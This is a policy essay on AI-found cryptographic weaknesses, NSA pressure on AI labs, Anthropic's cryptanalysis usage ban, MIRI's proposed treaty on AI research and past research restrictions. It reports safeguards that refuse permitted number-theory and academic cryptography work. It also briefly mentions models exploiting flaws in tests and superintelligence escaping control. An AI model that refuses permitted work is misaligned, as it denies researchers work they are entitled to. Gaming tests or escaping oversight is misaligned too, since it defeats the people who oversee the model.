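In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) explains that a secure internet connection relies on extremely hard mathematical puzzles. A patch can fix a mistake in the encryption code that lets an attacker get around the puzzle without solving it. But if somebody finds a faster way to solve the puzzle itself, there is no coding mistake to fix, and everyone who relies on that puzzle has to switch to a different one.

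Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found programming mistakes in several major encryption libraries, the shared code that many programs use to encrypt data. It later found flaws in the mathematics of cryptographic methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes a serious weakness the model found in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. The paper also describes a better attack the model found on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any working system.

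The later findings were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed, and the companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and which the US standards agency, NIST, has adopted to withstand future quantum computers.

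*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that "cracked" is the wrong word. Axios reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The encryption was weaker than experts had thought, but this does not mean that anyone can read a stranger's bank details.

Shortly before the government's warning in December, Anthropic had also published papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. Ben-Sasson describes an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the problems meant to withstand quantum computers. The joint statement describes that work as unrelated to the secret findings, but the work shows that AI systems are now testing the replacement encryption as well as the old kind.

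### Why the details stayed secret

The NSA warned on 2 December, as Castro notes, that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information, presumably in the hope of reading it later. A message recorded today stays vulnerable even if its sender switches to better encryption next year.

Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but gave little further explanation. They probably withheld the details because organisations will need a long time to replace the encryption itself, and naming a weak algorithm before then would show attackers where to look. The two companies had expected their own switch to take several years and now hope to finish in the first half of 2027. Attackers already knew from the announcement that there was something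 to find, and Wiener thought that knowledge was half the secret.

The recorded messages are a reason to keep the methods secret even longer. Researchers can usually publish a software flaw once most people have installed the patch. But if someone in 2030 published a way to break an old cipher, it would still help anyone who had stored messages encrypted with that cipher in 2026.

The secrecy also left the public unsure how serious the threat was. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in its own notice that day, the NSA wrote that the discoveries posed "a significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive data. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible if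 the NSA was thinking of government secrets that must be kept for decades, but the officials did not explain.

Investors could not tell what was at risk either. The companies' joint statement does not reveal whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve cryptography, a common type of public-key system that Bitcoin uses to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. Bitcoin still lost more than 20 per cent of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Two days after the joint statement, the *New York Times* named elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern.

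### Private talks and a public warning

Most of what is known about the months before December comes from reporters' anonymous sources. The main accounts are a Reuters story of 6 December, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, and an Axios article of the same day, which a LessWrong user reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026).

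| Date in 2026 | Event | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | AI companies tell officials that their models are progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics relevant to encryption | Axios, which named no sources |
| October | Anthropic pauses its AI cryptography research | Reuters, from one unnamed source |
| November | Google's cryptography research all but stops | Reuters, from two unnamed sources |
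| By 30 November | OpenAI pauses work on possible breakthroughs | News reports |
| 2 December | The government discloses that AI companies have made discoveries, and the NSA urges an immediate switch to post-quantum encryption | Official statements |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that the discoveries are theirs | Joint statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reveals that the NSA is considering new restrictions | Reuters, from two unnamed sources |
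| 8 December | Anthropic bans customers from using its models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography | Anthropic's announcement |

Reuters's sources said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, but Axios reported that the Trump administration had asked them to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Some later coverage also confused the dates. *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research* (Oreskovic, 2026) attributes to OpenAI the October pause that Reuters attributed to Anthropic.

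"Pause" may be too strong a word for what the agency wanted. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs 2026), an essay by University of Michigan cryptographer Paul Grubbs, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December that the NSA had asked the labs to stop their investigations but to let small teams continue in cooperation with the agency. If that account is right, the research continued, but fewer people could do it and the government could watch.

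Axios wrote that the secret had held for months, but outsiders had begun to guess. On 22 October, Birch (2026) passed on an observation in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that none of the 376 mathematics papers OpenAI had released was about cryptography. Mowshowitz quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought the labs were almost certainly sitting on "one or more bombshells". Bostrom's warning about concealment applied here, since anyone could have noticed the gap by reading a list of titles.

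Axios also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after the NSA examined them, and likened this to "a secret regulatory regime". The report did not name the models or explain what was wrong with them. If the report is right, the review that companies agreed to in August was already less voluntary than it appeared.

### The reported proposals and their legal basis

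Sources told Reuters that the NSA has shown AI companies possible rules. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result produced with AI's help.

A clearance requirement would let the government choose who does the research. Staff on sensitive government projects often need clearances, but officials have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Experts told Reuters that the rule would probably shut out many of the labs' foreign employees, who might even lose access to work they had written themselves, as Wheatley recounts. After the June export order, Just Security proposed a vetting scheme designed to avoid such exclusions.

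The first look has a precedent in the condition the National Science Foundation put on Leonard Adleman's grant in 1980. The foundation could impose it because it funded the research. AI companies fund their own, so the NSA would need another source of authority, and nobody outside the government seems to know what that would be. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how officials would impose them, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) also describes the agency's legal authority as unclear.

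Existing law only partly helps the NSA. The Commerce Department could perhaps require a licence before a lab shared controlled technology with foreign staff, but that would not give the NSA a right to see the lab's results. The government can ordinarily classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, and that does not include a company's own mathematics. A rule against publishing would probably be challenged as a prior restraint, as the licensing of encryption code was in the 1990s.

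The government needs no statute to ask a company to stop its own research, because the company may stop whenever it likes. There is also no order for a judge to review. After the June export order, the companies had reason to take such a request seriously.

### A usage rule that reaches every customer

Academics do not need the NSA's permission to study cryptography, and no reported proposal would change that directly. But many academics now use commercial AI models, and the companies that own those models can decide what the models will help with.

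In August 2026, after finishing two papers with a colleague, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik described a method the pair call "AI grinding". The model proposes many ideas, and the researchers don't trust any idea until it has been checked. Most ideas fail, but language models are very good at trying mathematical tricks that people might never think of, and checking an idea is often easy. A researcher who loses access to the model can still come up with ideas, but far fewer of them.

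Anthropic changed its rules on 8 December to forbid customers from using Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems its security relies on (*Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*). The company also added safeguards to Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to block such requests. The safeguards cover attacks on today's standard algorithms, on their post-quantum replacements and on the design of secure communication protocols.

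Anthropic does not intend to block ordinary security work. Customers should still be able to add encryption to an app, look for bugs in cryptography code, replace outdated ciphers and follow current best practice. But the company acknowledges that the safeguards may block work that its policy allows, including designing new cryptography and researching number theory and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve. The safeguards may also flag permitted work by mistake, and customers can report these errors. They apply to everyone, even members of the company's Cyber Verification Program.

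TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption* (2026) quotes a short explanation from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that AI was improving rapidly at mathematics and cryptography and that "our safeguards need to keep pace." No public evidence shows that the NSA asked for this rule, although the proposals Reuters had reported two days earlier included limits on commercial users. In the joint statement, OpenAI had also promised to strengthen the safeguards on its models.

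Anthropic expects the new safeguards to affect less than 0.006 per cent of sessions on Opus. That is a small burden on customers as a whole, but cryptographers are a tiny share of those customers and could be affected far more often. For example, if people used Opus for ten million sessions in a week, the safeguards could affect up to 600. If cryptography researchers accounted for only 1,000 of the ten million, the safeguards could affect more than half of their sessions without exceeding Anthropic's estimate. These numbers are invented, but only a rate for researchers in the affected fields would rule out a similar result. The estimate also leaves out Fable and Mythos, which a mathematician might prefer for a very hard problem.

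Colleagues had already told Grubbs that models had refused to help with their ordinary academic research, including some work that the same models would have done a few weeks earlier. These accounts are second-hand, and Grubbs does not count the refusals or describe the requests, but Anthropic's admission about number theory makes them easy to believe.

The rule also applies much earlier in the research than the controls of the 1970s did. Joseph Meyer could only warn the engineers about papers they had already written. A classifier can block a researcher's first question, before there is any result, and if the researcher then abandons the idea, the only record of it may be in the company's logs. A researcher who objects has little legal recourse, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. To hold the government responsible, the researcher would first have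 to show that officials had pressured the company to refuse.

The researcher can try another model. Wheatley cites some experts' estimate that the best Chinese AI systems are about 90 days behind the American ones, and Chinese labs such as DeepSeek release open-weight models. An American professor testing an American encryption standard might therefore end up using a Chinese model.

### The case for government control

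In a podcast released on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". He called encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, and he thinks the government is right to decide how companies conduct such work and "who sees what when".

There is a good argument for this view. A weakness in widely used encryption affects people worldwide who have never dealt with the company that found it. The company does not know which military systems rely on the algorithm, or whether a foreign government has already found the same weakness. The NSA may know both. Axios considered it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis, and praised the secret cooperation as "smart, proactive thinking". The view also carries some weight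 because Altman was accepting limits on OpenAI's own research, although the limits on customers would affect people who had no part in the decision.

According to Grubbs, the NSA responded on 8 December that its work with AI companies was meant to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and that it did not want to slow technological progress. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) also describes the agency as disputing reports that it had asked for a pause. The reply, as Grubbs summarises it, is not quite a denial, because the agency could have asked three companies to pause one kind of research without wanting to slow AI in general.

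Axios reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. This fear is reasonable, because a stolen method could be short enough to memorise, and the victims might not find out for years that someone was reading their messages. AI companies mostly handle their own security. If they can't reliably protect a discovery whose damage nobody could quickly repair, postponing it may be safer than making it and trying to guard it.

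Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, suggested on 8 December that some dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, might belong only in government institutions and national laboratories. He also wanted the government to test advanced models before release and cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Grubbs's essay summarises all three ideas.

Smith's proposal has the advantage of letting the research continue. Publicly employed scientists could look for weaknesses without pressure to please customers or beat a competitor, and they could work with people who already hold clearances. Weapons laboratories such as Sandia have long done secret research this way. But a company cannot remove an AI model's code-breaking ability and hand it over, because that ability comes from the same mathematical skill that customers use for other things. The company would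 have to make its public model worse at mathematics or filter requests, and Anthropic has admitted that its filter may catch number theory. Verifying customers would be less restrictive, since a company could then give a known cryptographer more freedom than an anonymous user.

### The case against it

Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks broad restrictions would be a disaster. Grubbs mainly fears that the NSA could gain, "without firing a shot", the control over independent cryptography research that it failed to get in earlier disputes. If the companies stopped serving university researchers, the agency wouldn't have to defend a licensing system in court or persuade universities to cooperate.

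Grubbs expects little visible harm at first. Professors would complain and return to working out proofs by hand. Over several years, some would move to European universities and others would join AI labs, where their research would in effect be classified. Talented students from abroad would study elsewhere. In industry, Grubbs suspects that large companies such as Google and Oracle would negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers could not. Grubbs, whose own work is at stake, made these forecasts within days of the events. The prediction about exceptions seems the most likely to come true, because only a handful of the largest firms attended the August briefing on the government's framework.

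Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argues that limits on finding flaws would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He also doubts that the NSA can be trusted to act only as a defender. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, shares that doubt and told Reuters that with the NSA, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that the agency had secretly tried to weaken encryption, partly by influencing Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating keys that NIST later withdrew.

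That history is a stronger objection to the first look than to the pause, which leaves everyone equally ignorant of any weaknesses. A first look could give the NSA a list of weaknesses that nobody else knows about, and the agency would then have to choose between warning the people at risk and reading their messages.

Other critics think the restrictions would fail to achieve their aim. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. If Chinese labs are about three months behind, a pause that began in October could already have used up most of the American lead. The three-month figure is an estimate of general ability, however, and a lab may be further behind in a specialised branch of mathematics. One source said that Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated by the pause. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*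 (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts insist that controls on research would harm national security.

Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that tests make cryptography stronger. The paper was published the day before the joint statement, in which Anthropic and OpenAI defended their own tests and cited with approval its point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, Anthropic closed its models to outsiders who wanted to run the same kind of tests.

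### Repair and attack

Castro and Grubbs both argue that the restrictions would hinder people trying to repair encryption. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework calls for comparing how much the restrictions would hinder repair with how much they would hinder attack, and the answer depends on the particular research.

Much of the repair is routine work that an organisation can do without knowing which algorithm is weak or why. It has to find where it uses old encryption and install the new standards. Anthropic's rule permits this, and engineers should notice little difference if the classifiers work as intended. Grubbs's warning that poorly designed safeguards would impede the response is more convincing when applied to the specialists who must judge how serious a weakness is, compare the alternatives and design replacements.

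Those specialists also need to attack the replacements, because cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it. AI can help, as it did with HAWK. According to Birch, HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Mythos Preview found the weakness, working largely on its own for about 60 hours. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the method from NIST's evaluation before the public depended on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, since the world was just choosing its new encryption.

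The December rule might have allowed the work on HAWK, which was never widely used. But it plainly covers attacks on the post-quantum standards that companies are now hurrying to install. If one of those standards has a flaw, it would be far better to learn of it in 2027 than after companies have finished switching.

The rule would also hinder some attackers, but it would have the least effect on those best able to exploit a weakness. A criminal with no mathematical training who rents access to Claude would lose a capable assistant. If Axios is right that breaking encryption would still take a great deal of computing power, that criminal could not have exploited most discoveries anyway. A foreign intelligence service has its own mathematicians and can use models whose makers ignore the NSA. The rule may still be useful against an amateur who would find a method and post it online for others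 to exploit.

Keeping methods of attacking the old encryption secret helps defenders more than publishing them would, because defenders already know they should switch and the details would mostly help attackers. So the critics' claim is right about testing the new standards but wrong about publishing attacks on the old ones. Anthropic's rule could have blocked attacks on the old algorithms for everyone while letting verified cryptographers test the replacements. That would carry some risk, because a verified user might leak or sell a serious flaw in a standard that everyone was about to adopt.

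The NSA could run such tests with its own staff or with cleared teams at the companies. Outsiders would then have to trust the agency's word that a standard was sound, which is hard to ask after Dual_EC_DRBG. A firm deadline for telling NIST about any flaw would help, but the published accounts of the first-look proposal mention no disclosure deadline.

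## A proposed treaty ban on some AI research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to agree to a treaty that forbids a wide range of AI research in every country. The ban would cover much more than the one branch of research that the NSA reportedly asked three companies to pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the text for MIRI's technical governance team in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and colleagues published a later version in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI.

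The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely result of building a superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, which might have to last decades.

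The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that ran it from day to day. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Anyone planning to use more than 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners of computing clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many.

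### What the articles would forbid

Article VIII restricts training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing power it needs. It also covers ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, better manufacturing of AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. Research on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities.

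A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Member countries would have to stop prohibited work and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The division could change the boundaries, and in an emergency the technical body's director could change them immediately for up to thirty days. Researchers could ask for a ruling on where the boundaries lie.

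Article IV would also help enforce the research ban. Anyone training a model with more than 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

Under Article IX, each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the limits to them and punish violations. It would also run a secure channel for people who accidentally made a forbidden discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that the leading conferences draw about 70,000 people. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The draft also cites a gentler precedent, an international centre that gave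 former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work from 1994.

Article X would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, along with family members and close associates. Employers could not dismiss or blacklist them, governments could not prosecute them or cancel their visas, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting. They could report anonymously, and member countries would offer them asylum. The draft does not offer rewards, which some governments might see as paying citizens to betray their country.

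A member could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval. But the United States and China would both have to approve, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious gap because they are the two countries most able to run a secret project. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the procedure follows one in the Chemical Weapons Convention that gives the inspected country no right to refuse, although no country has yet used it.

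The ban would apply mainly to new work. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, so the draft restricts old models only by capping their further training at 10²³ operations. Article VIII has no rule for papers already in print. Engineers could presumably keep using published methods on the approved list. But if the division later prohibited a line of research, a professor might not be allowed to teach an existing paper on it, even though students could still download the paper.

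### Why a limit on computing weakens

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary in this case because a limit on computing power holds AI capabilities down only while training methods stay the same.

Suppose training a dangerous model would take 100 times as much computing as the treaty allows. If better methods halved the computing needed seven times, it would fall below the limit, and a lab could train the model legally. At the RAND study's rate of one halving every eight months, that would take less than five years.

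The draft uses a slightly faster rate, a threefold fall each year. Governments could keep lowering the limits to match, but they would soon be unable to lower them any further.

| Years after the treaty starts | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ model from the start | Unmonitored cluster size for equal protection, in H100s |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
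| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |

MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so if governments kept lowering the limits, inspectors would have to monitor home computers by the fourth year. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. If governments left the limits unchanged, 16 hidden H100s could by then train a model in about nine days that was as capable as a 10²⁴ FLOP model that would have taken them two years to train at the start.

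Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested that the computing needed to match an existing model might be falling by a factor of 60 each year. If so, the table's four years would shrink to about one.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also concludes that a computing cap alone would not pause progress, and *The Closing Window* (2026) borrows the draft's research restrictions for its own plan. But the strength of the argument depends on how long the halt must last. At the average rate, governments could maintain the halt for the first two years mostly by lowering the limits, but a halt of decades would depend much more on the research ban.

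### Separating safety from capability

Deciding which research to ban is harder. The halt is supposed to give scientists time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but many alignment methods would also make models more capable. For example, models sometimes exploit a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem, which Scher and colleagues cite as evidence that alignment is far from solved. A training method that stopped this behaviour would improve safety, but it would probably also help models solve more problems, so Article VIII might forbid it.

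The exemption for particular applications has a similar weakness. Google researchers presented the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, so a reviewer then could reasonably have treated it as an application and exempted it.

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" could also exclude small improvements that add up to a large one. If each paper cut the computing needed by about 1 per cent, roughly 110 papers would produce the threefold yearly fall that worries MIRI, yet no single paper's improvement would be dramatic. According to the draft's notes, the prohibition would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, which is much broader than the article itself. A parallel Article VIII, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closer to the notes. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind leading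 models that would make AI better, or more efficient to develop, deploy or use, as well as research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. That wording would cover the small papers, but also a great deal of ordinary computer science.

The draft's best answer is the controlled category, under which the division could let the work on cheating continue with supervision. Scher suggests that inspectors could review research plans in advance and papers before publication. This might work for a few large laboratories. For everyone else, the legality of a project would depend on a committee's judgment about what a result might later make possible, which is the kind of judgment the NSA got wrong about public-key cryptography. The ban still lacks its most important definition, that of the research it would prohibit, because Scher's 2026 paper leaves this out of its scope.

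### Finding the research

Much of the research would be hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and the treaty would leave twice that amount unmonitored.

Scher replies that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depended on scale. Someone working in secret could come up with an idea using a few chips but would need many more to find out whether it worked at scale.

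The same paper lists 28 ways to detect or discourage violations. For example, inspectors could have an AI system screen a company's code, and police could run sting operations against researchers willing to join a secret project. Scher is more open than the draft to paying informants, and notes that the US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The list also includes lie detectors, though Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

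The ban would not have to catch everyone, because most researchers obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a fall to 10 per cent would stretch the table's four years to forty. Progress would probably slow by less, since the people who carried on might be unusually able or determined, but even a much smaller slowdown would help the computing limits last.

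AI systems that do research themselves are a greater threat to the plan. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by themselves. That assumption is less plausible now, since a model that could find the weakness in HAWK largely on its own can probably help to improve training methods too. Scher now expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor what existing models were working on, which the draft was meant to avoid.

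Critics also worry that a system for tracking researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept the risk and suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They think the alternative is worse, because without a halt perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This comparison will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely soon.

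### Free speech, and countries that refuse

American courts do not let a treaty override constitutional rights, so the ban would have to comply with the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which would be very difficult for a paper describing how to make training 1 per cent cheaper. Scher supports the treaty and helped write it.

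Mark and Scher model their proposal on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether such secrecy is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Later rulings on encryption code did not settle it either.

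Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding. In the United States, restricting funding would be much easier than restricting publication, because an agency can decline to pay for research without forbidding anyone to speak. The government could also defend limits on what people run on large computers more easily than limits on what they write.

Some countries might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would need a couple of years. Members would therefore deny outsiders AI chips and could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb facilities where someone was trying to build superintelligence. A country that withdrew would have to give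 a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

Access to chips might well persuade most governments to join, as intended in the draft, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But a mathematician in a country outside the treaty could find a more efficient training method with a handful of chips and post it online, where every secret project inside the coalition could read it. Bombing a data centre would not stop the method from spreading.

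### Securing the labs instead

A narrower approach would leave the research legal and try to stop others from stealing the results. War on the Rocks (2025) argues that labs working towards artificial general intelligence resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary businesses. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise want the US government to treat lab security as its own responsibility.

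In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo explains that companies spend too little on security because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage, and because one that spent heavily could fall behind competitors that did not. Level 5 is a standard meant to withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services. According to IFP, the think tank behind the proposal, reaching it would require work on hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations, with the NSA helping companies check their code. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the NSA offer AI developers voluntary help in detecting threats. The graded vetting that Just Security proposed would fit into the same programme.

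These measures would burden far fewer people than the treaty. They would mostly affect employees of a few companies, who have already agreed to keep secrets, and academics could keep publishing. They would raise fewer free speech problems, and the United States could adopt them without China's consent.

Lab security measures would not stop a company from building a dangerous system itself, or a rival from discovering the same method independently. Someone who mainly fears that criminals or a foreign government will steal a model should still prefer them to a ban, because they deal with that danger at a much lower cost. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape its makers' control will find them almost useless, because a perfectly guarded lab could still build it. The choice depends mostly on which danger seems more likely.

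Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They describe a gradual route to the treaty, in which the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would begin tracking chips and research at home. Some people in the industry now want similar preparations. In a statement reproduced in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, signatories including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, a request that falls well short of a ban on research.

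## What earlier restrictions did to legitimate research

A ban like MIRI's would stop some research on purpose, which its supporters accept for the sake of safety. Critics of restrictions, including much milder ones, also worry that researchers would drop lawful work because they were afraid or tired of waiting, or would leave for another field or country. A government can lift a ban to let the research it stopped resume, but it has much less control over whether researchers return to the subjects or countries they left.

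Most of the evidence for a chilling effect consists of complaints. To measure the effect, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in output among researchers affected by a restriction with the change among similar researchers who were not. If papers in a restricted field fell by 30 per cent while papers in a similar unrestricted field fell by 10 per cent, the restriction may explain the other 20 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the restriction, which nobody can check directly.

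### Two bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people.

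In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Nature* and *Science* print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Health officials tracking the virus in Asia would have needed those details, but the government had no system for sharing them with only some people. On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's. Members had by then read revised papers, which made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than they had thought, and had heard in private how the results might help officials watch for dangerous strains. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

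The dispute delayed the papers by a few months but stopped experiments for longer. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers promised to suspend this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The US government also wrote rules for "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that somebody could directly misapply to cause serious harm. From March 2012, agencies had to review projects they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins if the work might, for example, make one of them spread more easily. In October 2014 the White House stopped funding experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten. Some of the exempted researchers had been adapting MERS to mice so they could test vaccines. The other 11 projects remained ineligible for federal money until December 2017, when officials replaced the pause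 with case-by-case review.

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to replace it. Until they did, the order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives pathogens harmful new abilities. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. In July NIH reportedly suspended dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis. Officials missed the September 2025 deadline for the replacement policy, so researchers still had no final definition of what the government would not fund.

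NIH halted 21 projects in 2014. That is a fair count of the work stopped on purpose, but it leaves out proposals that researchers decided not to write.

### Anthrax, Ebola and an ordinary bacterium

Earlier rules on dangerous pathogens allow a better comparison. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians in 2001, killing five people, Congress limited who could possess the most dangerous pathogens. Laboratories had to register, and staff had to pass security checks.

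Beatrice Dias and colleagues counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola, which the new rules covered, and on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules did not cover. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) gives their figures.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
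|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* (comparison) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

A paper on anthrax therefore cost almost six times as much as before. But *Klebsiella* papers also cost about 1.5 times as much, although no new rules applied to them. If anthrax and Ebola papers were subject to the same general rise, the remaining increase was a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

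Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for this research surged after the attacks, and new money often pays for buildings and equipment years before it leads to papers. Morse adds that Dias and colleagues did not account for changes in the kind of research, or for the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. The objection is sound, although Morse worked for the agency that runs much of the programme and helped design the original rules.

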